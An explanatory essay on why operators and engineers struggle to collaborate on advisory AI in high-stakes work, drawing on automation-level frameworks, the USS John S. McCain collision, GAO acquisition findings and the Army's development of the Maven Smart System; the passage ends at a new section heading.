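# Operators, engineers and AI in operational teams: why close partnering is difficult and how to start with advisory AI

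## What is a human-AI team, and what makes an AI advisory?

A human-AI team is a group of people and AI systems that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. Defence writers usually call it a human-machine team. A battle manager, the officer who directs aircraft from a control room, may work with a program that proposes which fighter should meet which threat. A nurse may work with one that scans patients' readings and warns of an infection before the symptoms are obvious. The battle manager and the nurse both have to decide quickly, and a wrong decision can kill someone.

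*Operators*, such as battle managers, nurses and the controllers of a power station or data centre, do this work and are accountable for it. *Engineers* build, adapt or maintain the AI system. Some engineers belong to the same organisation as the operators, while others work for a supplier, perhaps in another city, and may never have watched a shift where their system will run.

An organisation that brings AI into such work therefore has two partnerships to maintain. Operators work with engineers while the engineers build the system and each time they change it. This partnership runs over months and consists largely of talk between people with different training and different bosses. Operators also work with the AI whenever the system is in use. These exchanges may last a few seconds at a time and mostly involve figures on a screen.

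### How trouble with the engineers becomes trouble with the AI

An engineer has to answer many questions about the operators' work, such as which data the system reads, which options it may offer, what counts as a good outcome, when to raise an alarm and what the operator will do when it sounds. If no operator supplies an answer, the engineer guesses and builds the guess into the software. The operator encounters it later, during a shift, usually with no sign that it was a guess.

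Two errors can follow. *Over-reliance* means accepting advice that is wrong, and *automation bias* is the tendency to do so because a machine gave it. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. A system that rests on a mistaken picture of the work invites both. Some of its bad advice will get through because it looks authoritative and the operator is busy. An operator who catches a few such mistakes may then stop reading the advice at all, including on the days when it is correct. (Good contact with operators is no guarantee, since people can also lean too heavily on a system that engineers designed with full knowledge of the job.)

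Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The program was conventional automation, not AI, and its designers had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and counter it within seconds. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, notes that crews do not always react as designers expect. It reports that, after the crashes, aviation authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE, one for safety assurance and one for human factors, to work out how safety assessments should deal with crew behaviour. Analysts already had to record the crew response they expected to each failure, but a separate human-factors team did the work behind those entries, and the industry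 had no agreed document on how to validate them.

Late feedback makes the problem worse. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites the complaint that US military purchasing can limit operators' feedback to the last stage of testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Operators may then have to work with a system even though they know exactly what is wrong with it. Sweeney, an Air Force officer, wants engineers inside operational units for this reason.

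### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether the AI is a member of the team or a piece of its equipment. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for work on user interfaces, is the leading advocate of calling it a "tool", or a "supertool" if it is more capable. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews the dispute and gives two parts of his case. He argues that calling AI a teammate leads designers to imitate human abilities, when computers are valuable for the abilities people lack, and that it plays down human responsibility. He says the operator of a good tool should "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". Another review, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), explains that if agency is spread across a team of people and machines, it becomes unclear who answers for the result. Where the work is dangerous, responsibility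 is surely the more important concern, because a court martial can try a battle manager and a regulator can strike off a nurse, but neither can discipline a program.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, makes a good case for calling people and AI a team. It defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own roles and responsibilities and come together for a particular goal. A dog and its handler fit this definition, even though the dog is not a person and the handler stays in control. The report treats who controls whom as a separate question from whether a team exists. On this view, the word "teammate" is useful because it connects human-AI work to more than three decades of research on how teams succeed and fail.

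An experiment that the committee cites shows why that research might matter. Two people and a piece of software worked as a crew to control a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages with the people in a restricted form of English, but it didn't send them information before they needed it, as a practised crew member would. They had to keep asking for it, and the crew dealt with its targets more slowly. The people then gradually began to communicate in the same way as the software, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. An engineer who tested the software as a tool, one message at a time, could easily have approved it.

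The two camps are largely answering different questions. Shneiderman is concerned with who bears responsibility, and the committee with what designers should build and test for. An organisation can hold the operator alone responsible and still test whether the AI delivers information when the crew needs it. McCarthy describes a third group of researchers who drop both words, speak of "joint activity", and measure how well people and machines perform together, which seems sensible whatever one calls the machine. However, according to Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, recent work by the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson suggests that calling an AI a teammate may make people less willing to work with it.

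*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a defence paper, offers a more practical definition of teaming, based on a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the human and the machine. Artillery does not meet this definition, because gunners know what the gun can do and can predict the result, barring mishaps. A drone that classifies targets by itself does, because its output can change what its operator does next. An AI that only gives advice can also qualify, if the operator's decisions change what it recommends next.

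Advisory AI is the least team-like arrangement that researchers study as a human-AI team, and also the most common. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the team divided roles, leadership and communication. The largest group, with 18 experiments, paired one person with one AI. In most of these, the AI gave a recommendation and the person made the final decision. Hughes and Habli found it hard to say what made such an AI more than a tool. A strict definition, which required the AI to have unique capabilities and people to see it as a teammate, would have excluded 25 of the 54 experiments. They also warn against applying results from one kind of team to another. In some of the experiments, a person and an AI shared the lead in a video game of football with cars, and a finding about leadership there is unlikely to help a nurse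 decide whether to believe a warning.

### Levels and functions of automation

An *advisory AI* offers information or recommendations and takes no operational action until a person decides. An *acting AI* carries out operational actions itself, with or without a person supervising. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, introduced a ten-level scale for the range between a bare display and a machine that runs alone. Most later writers cite the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which is paraphrased below.

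| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once a person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed delay unless a person vetoes | Vetoing in time |
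| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | Waiting for a report that may not come |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything, with no regard to the person | Nothing |

A person is *in the loop* if the system needs their approval for each action, which is true up to level 5. A person is *on the loop* if they supervise the system and can intervene. This clearly describes level 6, but it describes levels 7 and 8 only if the operator finds out early enough to stop or reverse what the machine has begun. Advisory AI covers levels 2 to 5, as well as systems that supply information and leave the options to the operator. Level 5 is a borderline case because the machine carries out the action, but only after a person approves it.

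A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each one separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The infection warning on a hospital ward might gather and analyse every patient's readings without human help but have no authority over treatment, so no single level of automation describes it.

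Shneiderman objects to the ladder for a different reason: it implies that more automation must mean less human control. The alternative is a chart with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and McCarthy reports that designers should usually aim high on both. A common example is the digital camera, which can set focus and exposure by itself while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. Critics reply that cameras are too simple for us to learn much from them about teams that do several hard things at once.

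### One refuelling problem at four levels

A problem in Sweeney's brief illustrates these distinctions. Four aircraft are defending a valuable asset against a probable attack, and at least two must stay on guard at all times. They refuel in pairs from an airborne tanker, which then moves to an unplanned position. The problem is to find the fuel level at which the first pair must now leave so that it can refuel and return while the second pair still has enough fuel to reach the tanker.

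Some round numbers show what is at stake. Each aircraft burns 50 kg of fuel a minute and must reach the tanker with at least 1,000 kg left. The tanker fills a pair in 10 minutes. If the flight to the tanker takes *t* minutes, the first pair is away for 2*t* + 10 minutes, and the second pair must wait that long and then fly *t* minutes itself. All four aircraft therefore need, at the moment the first pair leaves,

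50 × (3*t* + 10) + 1,000 kg.

The first pair must leave for the tanker at 3,000 kg if the tanker is 10 minutes away, and at 4,500 kg if it is 20 minutes away. If the tanker moves from 10 to 20 minutes away when every gauge reads 5,000 kg, the first pair has 10 minutes before it must go instead of 40. A crew that still waited until 3,000 kg would find out too late, because when the first pair came back, the second would have only 500 kg left, enough for 10 minutes of a 20-minute flight.

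The sum is easy at a desk, but Sweeney argues that it is taxing for someone who is also watching for an attack, and that people in that position fall back on rules of thumb. In practice, the sum is more complicated because fuel burn and refuelling rates vary.

Suppose first that the AI only *displays data*. It gathers the tanker's new position, the distances and the four fuel readings, and puts them on one screen. The battle manager has to notice that the old limit no longer holds, work out the new one and give the order. Of the four functions, the AI has automated only information gathering.

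An AI that *recommends* also does the analysis, then proposes a choice, such as sending pair A away within 10 minutes, before its fuel falls below 4,500 kg. The battle manager weighs this and decides whether to radio the order. This is level 4, where a gap between operators and engineers would show. Suppose pair A carries the only long-range missiles left, but the program compares only fuel because the engineers never learned that battle managers care which pair stays behind. If a battle manager follows its advice and sends pair A away as the enemy approaches, they have over-relied on the program. But a battle manager who now ignores the program altogether because of a similar mistake last week will also ignore the 4,500 kg figure, which is correct.

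At level 5 the AI *acts after approval*. When the battle manager presses a button, the system sends the new orders to the pilots and reserves the slot at the tanker. This saves perhaps half a minute of radio talk, but it may also remove an informal check, because a pilot who hears the order from a person can point out that pair A has the missiles.

Finally, the AI may *act alone*. At level 6, it announces that pair A will leave in 20 seconds unless somebody objects. At level 7, pair A is already on its way when the battle manager reads about it, and calling it back uses fuel that the plan did not allow for. The battle manager is still responsible for the asset. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch, because one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The battle manager then has to monitor the AI, which adds work for someone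 whose workload was the reason for automating the calculation.

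## Why do operators and engineers find it hard to work together?

Even careful engineers can leave something like pair A's missiles out of a refuelling program, because several ordinary obstacles, most of them older than AI, keep what operators know from reaching engineers. Some of these obstacles also keep what engineers know from reaching operators.

### A poor description of the problem

An AI project often starts with a request from a manager who neither does the operational work nor writes the software. Suppose a hospital manager asks for a program that predicts which patients will develop an infection. The nurses may already know which patients are at risk, and want help deciding which of six of them to see first. If so, the engineers could build what the manager asked for and the nurses would have little use for it.

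In 2024, RAND, an American policy research institute, published a study that identified five main causes of AI project failure from interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers who had built AI models in companies or universities. The most common was that leaders misunderstood the problem they wanted AI to solve, or explained it badly to the technical staff. Other projects failed because organisations lacked suitable data, focused on using the newest technology instead of solving their users' problems, lacked the computing systems to deploy a finished model, or picked a problem that was too hard for AI. Interviewees also had trouble with agile development, in which programmers deliver work in short cycles, because they could not promise how long it would take to explore new data.

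The RAND study is better evidence of what frustrates engineers than of why projects fail. As Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out, most of the interviewees were engineers without management jobs, who may be quick to blame the people above them. RAND did not set out to interview operators, either. Managers, and operators such as nurses, might have put some of the blame on engineers. The study's best-known figure, that more than 80% of AI projects fail, comes from earlier estimates, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear, although Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* treats it as a RAND result.

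### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Experienced operators respond to cues they no longer consciously notice. If an engineer asks how they decide, operators tend to recite the official procedure, which leaves out the exceptions. An engineer who watches a shift will see only the exceptions that come up during it.

Engineers also have to find the right people to ask. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes two projects from a study in which three Stanford researchers followed the software developers of a multinational fashion company from 2019 to 2023. In the first, the developers built a tool to help distribute products to shops. About ten specialists did this work, all in much the same way and under one boss. It was central to their job, so they gave the developers their time, and the project succeeded. The second tool was supposed to improve the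 ratio of a shop's sales to its payroll. For this, the developers needed the knowledge of nearly 200 store managers, who answered to different bosses and ran very different shops. Many of the managers also thought the ratio was peripheral to running a shop well. This project failed, even though the same developers had succeeded with the first.

Two projects in one company can't establish a general rule, especially since the researchers chose them for their clear contrast. But the comparison holds the engineers' ability roughly constant, which RAND's interviews could not do. It also suggests that a hospital with 30 wards may be harder for engineers to work with than a single control room, even if the software is the same.

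### Accuracy is not the same as a good result

Engineers need a number to judge whether today's model is better than yesterday's, and they usually choose some measure of how often the model is right. Operators care about what happens to the patient or the mission, which can go badly even when the model scores well on that measure.

Engineers can't tell from their data alone whether a warning program is worth having for a nurse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will develop an infection, and a program catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. It is right about 949 patients, an accuracy of 94.9%, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 980, or 98%. Competent engineers know that accuracy can mislead in this way and use other measures, such as the share of infections caught (here 90%). But the nurse gets 67 alarms, 49 of them false, and if she had already spotted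 15 of the 18 real cases, the program has found her three more patients and caused 49 wasted checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and what else she would have done with the time, and neither fact is in the engineers' data.

A case study in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) shows the same gap in a military setting. An imaginary drone operator must decide whether to let her drone finish its attack autonomously, since jamming may cut the video link. The drone's AI can't distinguish friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles, so she keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. Near the target, she must weigh the weak signal against the risk that dust clouds will confuse the AI. The agency's working group suggests that she needs an estimate of how likely the drone is to hit this target in these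 conditions. Engineers who worked only on improving the tracker's average accuracy might not think to show her that estimate.

Test conditions can widen the gap between operators and engineers. In *What, Why and When*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology arm, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) argue that designs for human-machine teams rely on good communications and time to think, which soldiers are unlikely to have in combat.

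Universities and professional bodies have helped to keep the two kinds of measurement apart. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people use computers in general, while those in human factors engineering study operators of dangerous systems, such as aircraft and industrial plants. According to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article in a computing magazine, human factors engineering has developed largely separately from human-computer interaction, although it has decades of findings on how people lose track of what an automated system is doing. A software engineer can therefore be well trained without having learned about these findings. Neogi and colleagues described the same split in aviation safety assessments.

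### Requirements fixed too early

A large organisation usually writes down what a system must do, signs a contract for it and waits for delivery. Operators discover what they need when they use the system, and by then changing it means negotiating again and probably paying more.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, measures how far the Pentagon has moved away from this. Its 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* covers large weapon programmes, most of which involve a good deal of software but few of which are AI projects. GAO compared 48 programmes with good commercial practice, and 45 said they used operator feedback or planned to. Only 13 had or planned a user agreement for development, a formal arrangement that helps keep operators involved throughout, so at least 32 used or planned to use feedback without one. The major programmes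 in GAO's portfolio take just over 12 years on average from start to delivery, which leaves a lot of time for informal contact to lapse.

A programme can collect operators' feedback and still leave little room to act on it. GAO credits the programme for a new B-52 bomber radar with collecting operators' feedback from the beginning, but the Air Force had fully defined the requirements before development started. When costs rose, the Air Force dropped five of the 25 planned radar capabilities, after spending time and money on developing them. The F-22 fighter's sensor programme asked for feedback on matters such as how the pilot's interface should work, but it settled the content of its next upgrade before development began. This limits how much pilots' experience with the current upgrade can change the next one.

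GAO has also pressed the armed services to include operators in their test plans. In late 2025 it recommended agreements setting out how testers would get continuing input from users. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Navy was the only service to reject that recommendation. In its new acquisition strategy, the Pentagon promises to build feedback from the front line into its programmes, and GAO is waiting to see whether it does.

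### Secrecy and security approval

An engineer without a clearance can't watch a classified operation or study its data. Staff on one programme told GAO that it takes eight months to a year to hire somebody from outside government, get them cleared and teach them enough to be useful. A commercial software team might release dozens of versions in that time.

Even when engineers have clearance, the data may sit on a network that isn't connected to theirs, so people have to move files between networks by hand. Operators and engineers will find it difficult to discuss data productively if they can't open the same files. The programme for the Long Range Standoff missile told GAO that moving files by hand made it harder to maintain a shared, up-to-date record of design and test data. During planning, a Navy aircraft programme had too few networks at the right classification level.

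Security approval adds another delay. Before software runs on a military network, an official has to accept its risk, and a significant change may need a fresh review. Suppose engineers can correct a confusing alarm in a week but the review takes three months. Operators then see about four versions a year, and someone who reported the alarm in January may still be working around it in April. They may reasonably conclude that reporting problems is pointless. Programmes sometimes make this worse by leaving security until late. The B-52 radar programme, for example, plans two key cybersecurity tests after production begins, when faults will be harder to fix.

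### Little time, short postings and different rewards

The operators whose advice is most valuable are also the ones a unit can least spare. A commander who lends an experienced battle manager to the engineers for a month loses that person now, while the benefit may go to another unit several years later.

Military people also change jobs often. If a posting lasts three years, the operator who explained the work at the start of a 12-year programme will have been replaced three or four times by the time the system arrives. The new operator may want something different, and won't know why the first one asked for a particular screen. The officials who manage the contract move on too. One programme office told GAO that it lost 38% of its core staff between December 2024 and December 2025 and replaced only a third of those who left.

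Suppliers have their own reasons to keep their distance from operators. They are paid to meet the contract, which may not cover a battle manager's good idea. Some also have a commercial interest in keeping control of the design. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike missile programme reported that contractors hesitated to adopt new standards for interchangeable parts, although the programme believed they would make later changes easier. Other programmes mentioned disputes or complications over who owns technical data. None of this requires bad faith, since a company that gives operators unlimited changes at a fixed price will soon lose money.

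### The collision of the USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The ship's steering system was conventional automation, not AI, and gave no advice, but the accident is one of the best-documented cases of operators and designers having different ideas of what a system does.

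The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the system, which put the steering and speed controls on touch screens. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the Navy told Congress that the system's key benefit was a smaller bridge crew with less work to do. A sailor at one console could steer the ship and set the speed of its two propeller shafts, or transfer either task to another console. If the sailor linked the shafts on the screen, which the Navy calls "ganging" them, changing the speed of one changed the speed of both.

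In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both consoles had to confirm a transfer of steering. In backup manual mode, another console could take the steering without anyone's agreement. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could take over immediately if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, also had good reason to use backup mode. The system had reported more than 60 steering faults that month, and he and two other captains agreed that its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. But he didn't realise that backup mode removed a safeguard, and according to Miller and colleagues, the danger wasn't clear to the Navy either.

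Shortly before 5:20 am, Sanchez saw that the young sailor at the helm was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring console (the lee helm), to take over the speed, and three misunderstandings followed.

1. During the transfer, somebody accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman turned his wheel, felt no response and reported a loss of steering. Both screens showed which console had control, but only in a small box of text, and neither sailor realised what had happened.
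2. The crew transferred the two shafts one at a time, which unlinked them. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept pushing, and the ship swung further left.
3. An officer told sailors at the stern to take over the steering. A large red button at each of the main steering stations takes control for the station where somebody presses it. Many of the crew thought that the button on the bridge sent control to the stern, so a sailor there pressed it and took the steering back. Control changed hands three times in 16 seconds.

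The tanker struck 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's first report. At no point had the steering actually broken down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, mainly blamed the Navy's management. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. In its full findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted, the NTSB also criticised the design, saying that the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". Tiredness and the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships also contributed. The investigators thought the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the red button at the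 helm as soon as the steering seemed to fail.

Training may explain more of this collision than design does, but training is hard to separate from contact with the engineers. The chief petty officer who trained the crew had received at most an hour's instruction himself. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* notes that the lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. The written procedures on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between consoles, and ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the documentation didn't mention the button for linking the shafts, so an instructor could have taught everything in the documents and still left the crew unprepared.

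Engineers also learned too little from sailors about the system's faults. Navy technicians sometimes disabled the touch screen so that an accidental tap would not move the rudder. When the Navy found that part of the system failed if it tracked more than 150 ships, it told sailors to delete some of the tracked ships before reaching the limit. These workarounds kept ships running but made the faults less visible to anyone who might have redesigned the system. Miller and colleagues report that the Navy's database of problems in major ship systems did not mention this system until after the collision. The Navy's review of its accidents that year criticised designers for adding automation to save money "without considering the effect to operators".

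The Navy first issued new instructions, which warned every destroyer's crew about accidental transfers and required captains to give steering and speed to separate sailors, as Sanchez had done. It also surveyed its crews, who most often asked for physical throttles, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the shipbuilding programmes, called the feedback "really eye-opening" and admitted that the controls had become overly complex. He said no Navy specification covered the design of the bridge, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it. Sailors may prefer whatever they learned first, but the NTSB had a separate argument for physical throttles: sailors can feel them move and can tell more easily whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, according to the military news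 site Task & Purpose.

The Navy agreed to change the controls and planned the first installation for 2020, but refitting the rest of the fleet took much longer. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from another destroyer practising on the new throttles almost six years after the collision, a year before their own ship was due to get them. One officer was pleased that the software included the crew's requests. By 2025 the Navy was also installing steering software that its own engineers had developed. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) reports that the first crew tried it on a replica bridge ashore and gave feedback, and that a human-factors specialist was helping with the design.

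### Which obstacles can management remove?

Management could remove several of these obstacles. It can check the description of a problem with the people who have it, judge engineers partly on operational results, pay suppliers to make changes after operators have tried the system, and count time spent with engineers as part of an operator's job. These changes cost money, but the Navy's experience suggests that they cost less than refitting a fleet.

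Some of the practices that make it hard for operators and engineers to work together exist for good reasons. An enemy who learns what a battle manager's program looks for can learn to avoid it, so an organisation should not open its data merely to make engineers' work easier. Security reviews also protect operators, who would suffer first from a corrupted system. Short postings give officers wider experience. Fixed requirements help companies compete fairly for a contract, because they are all pricing the same thing.

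Security rules have good reasons, but those reasons rarely justify the whole delay. Engineers need a clearance before they see secret data, but they could apply for it before the project starts. A programme could also get enough secure networks in place before it begins planning, and run the tests for its security review before production begins.

Skilled work is hard to put into words. No rule causes this difficulty and managers can't eliminate it, but engineers can reduce it by spending enough time beside operators to see what the procedures leave out. This is the main argument for embedding engineers with operators.

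## How have organisations brought engineers and operators together?

The best-documented attempt to develop military AI with engineers and operators working together is the Maven Smart System, a program that helps soldiers find targets and pass them up the chain of command for approval. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose units deploy abroad at short notice, shaped the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Corps did this.

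Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), led a team that interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. The team also watched developers and operators work together at one exercise. The interviewees had taken part in the project, and the corps had a formal agreement with the researchers and gave them data and access. The study is therefore a good source on how people worked but a weaker one on how well the system performed.

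### How the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring AI into military operations, starting with software that detects objects in drone video. Its head, the Marine intelligence officer Drew Cukor, wanted AI to connect the people who find targets with the people who fire at them. The Army had assigned an intelligence brigade to the project, but Cukor found keener partners in General Erik Kurilla and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, both of the 18th Airborne.

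The system they developed takin satellite images and other sensor data, and its algorithms mark objects that might be targets. Analysts check the marks, and commanders choose among the targets. The software then sends the request to a firing unit and later stores the damage assessment. Maven is an advisory AI because people approve each strike.

Development ran in 90-day cycles. The corps set goals for the next three months, the companies built or changed something, and soldiers used it in an exercise. Some exercises were simulations and others ended with live fire at practice targets. Whatever worked went into service, and the corps used soldiers' complaints to help set the next goals. Because the exercises were already scheduled, soldiers would soon try out any bad idea. A major American weapon programme typically takes 12 years, and a team working at this pace would have 48 chances to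 correct itself in that time.

Most military contracts would not have allowed this. About 70% of the money came through a broad agency announcement, a type of research contract that states a goal and invites companies to propose ways of reaching it. O'Callaghan could therefore change what he asked for as soldiers learned what was possible. Kurilla judged progress more by how efficiently the corps handled targets than by whether the developers had finished the planned features.

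Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited the others and could drop them. Sometimes it gave two companies the same task to see whose approach worked better. Another company tested the software continuously. Newcomers to defence work could join through a secure but unclassified network, so they avoided some of the delays that keep engineers from military data.

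Several companies also sent engineers to work beside the soldiers. At the exercises, Probasco's team saw the engineers teaching people to use the system and noting which features annoyed users. Engineers from Palantir, the software company that supplied the screens and the workflow, worked at the corps's base in North Carolina and went abroad with the corps.

Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed. It still worked, but they told the developers, who worked with them to improve it for different conditions. Probasco doesn't report how far accuracy fell or how long the repair took, so we can't judge from this episode how much embedding improved the system. A repair like this needs soldiers who use an algorithm often enough to notice it getting worse, and engineers they can reach who are free to change it. At other times soldiers switched off an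 algorithm that had become less accurate. Like the Navy's workarounds on its destroyers, this can hide a fault from the engineers.

Probasco gives much of the credit to leaders who were "trilingual", meaning that they understood military operations, the technology, and contracting. Contracting is easy to overlook, but an officer who knows what soldiers need and what an algorithm can do may still sign a contract that prevents anyone from changing the algorithm. Cukor had previously supervised purchasing for the Marines.

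### Can 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The project's most quoted result is Probasco's report that a Maven targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats this as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

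Taken literally, the claim means that one person with Maven can replace a hundred, but the 2,000 may be the wrong number. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report on the air campaign, lists 1,966 people working in the whole air operations centre on 21 March 2003. That centre ran the entire air war, including the tankers and transport aircraft, and urgent targets were only part of its work. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence, or somebody may have compared 20 people doing one job with the centre's entire staff.

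It is also unclear what the corps matched. Probasco refers to a cell for time-critical targets, which in 2003 were mostly attacked from the air, while CSET's summary of *Building the Tech Coalition* refers to the efficiency of artillery. Neither gives a unit, such as targets per hour or minutes from detection to firing. According to Air Force Magazine (2003), coalition aircraft attacked 156 "time-sensitive" and 686 "dynamic" targets in the 2003 campaign, or about 28 a day over roughly a month. Twenty people might manage that with fairly ordinary software, but the corps may not have had a daily count in mind.

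Even with the right numbers, an exercise is easier than a war, because the targets are for practice and nobody is shooting back. Satellites and networks also improved a great deal in the 20 years between the two. The 20 people presumably don't include the engineers or the people who prepared the algorithms' training data.

A controlled test would not be hard to design. The corps could give the same trained cell several similar sets of simulated targets and randomly assign each set to Maven or the cell's older tools. Observers would record the time taken, the targets missed, and the objects wrongly marked as targets, since a cell can go faster by checking less. Without such a test, it's reasonable to believe that a small team with Maven can do work that used to take many more people, but there is no sound basis for estimating the gain or for saying how much of it comes from AI and how much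 from having all the data on one screen.

The comparison measures a finished system against an old way of working, so even if it were exact, it would not show whether putting engineers beside soldiers made the system better. To learn that, we would need a similar unit that developed a similar system with engineers working apart from the soldiers, and no such unit exists.

### What got in the way

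Some of the resistance came from inside the Pentagon. When Cukor moved the project's attention and money to artillery, the intelligence officials who had expected to benefit lost out. The speed of the contracts also raised questions, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the programme twice. In 2022 the inspector general found that the team had managed its contracts well and mainly asked it to write down its methods so that others could copy them.

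Many soldiers at first thought the algorithms were useless for artillery, and changed their minds only after using them. Company leaders complained that some government staff looked down on them as "dirty contractors", which probably discouraged frank conversation.

Funding was a more awkward problem. Some companies started work before they had a contract, and others worked at a loss because they believed in the mission or wanted to improve their products. An organisation that copies the method should therefore expect it to cost more than the 18th Airborne's budget suggests. Small companies often can't afford to work unpaid, while a large one can accept early losses to win a customer who will later find it hard to leave.

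### How Maven spread

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after American forces had used it in the war with Iran. Palantir's original May 2024 contract was worth up to $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

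Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing because people like it. That is probably part of the reason, but commanders have also pushed it. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) credits a new commander and the operations staff with its adoption there. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so Marines who have to file them must use Maven whether or not they like it.

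I Corps, an Army headquarters that works mainly in the Pacific, introduced Maven in six weeks. Two officers described how in War Room's *Tech Adoption at Pace* (2025), a podcast from the US Army War College. One of the guests said that Maven halved the staff's processing time, but this is an estimate from someone describing their own project, and the War Room notes don't include how it was measured. I Corps could move quickly because another corps had already spent years working out with engineers what the system should do. Its experience is therefore better evidence that another unit can adopt a finished tool than that six weeks is enough to develop one.

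Training came late. In February 2026 the Army held a week of lessons for instructors. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes the training planned next: a standard eight-hour practical course for operators, lessons for officers at the staff college, and a course on building tools with little or no code. By August the Army was still introducing Maven at the staff college and hurrying to design classes, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026).

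Probasco attributes the delay to Maven not yet being a "programme of record", one with its own line in the defence budget, so the armed services did not feel obliged to organise training and maintenance. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it one by the end of September. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco argues that Maven grew so fast because it had "very little structure", and worries that formal status could stifle it. Both points can be true, because a corps that has engineers close by can do without a manual, but a system with a hundred thousand users probably needs one.

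Engineers can't sit beside 100,000 people as they could with the staff of one corps, and many of these people now want Maven for work on supplies or budgets. The Marines, who had about 5,500 users in one month of 2026, have opened the system to every command and encouraged each one to appoint somebody to lead its introduction. Terrill doesn't say whether these appointees will be able to get the software changed. If they can't, they will be able to support users but not arrange repairs like the weather one.

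### Who pays, and who can change the software?

Other organisations have brought engineers and operators together in different ways, and they differ most in what happens after the first version works.

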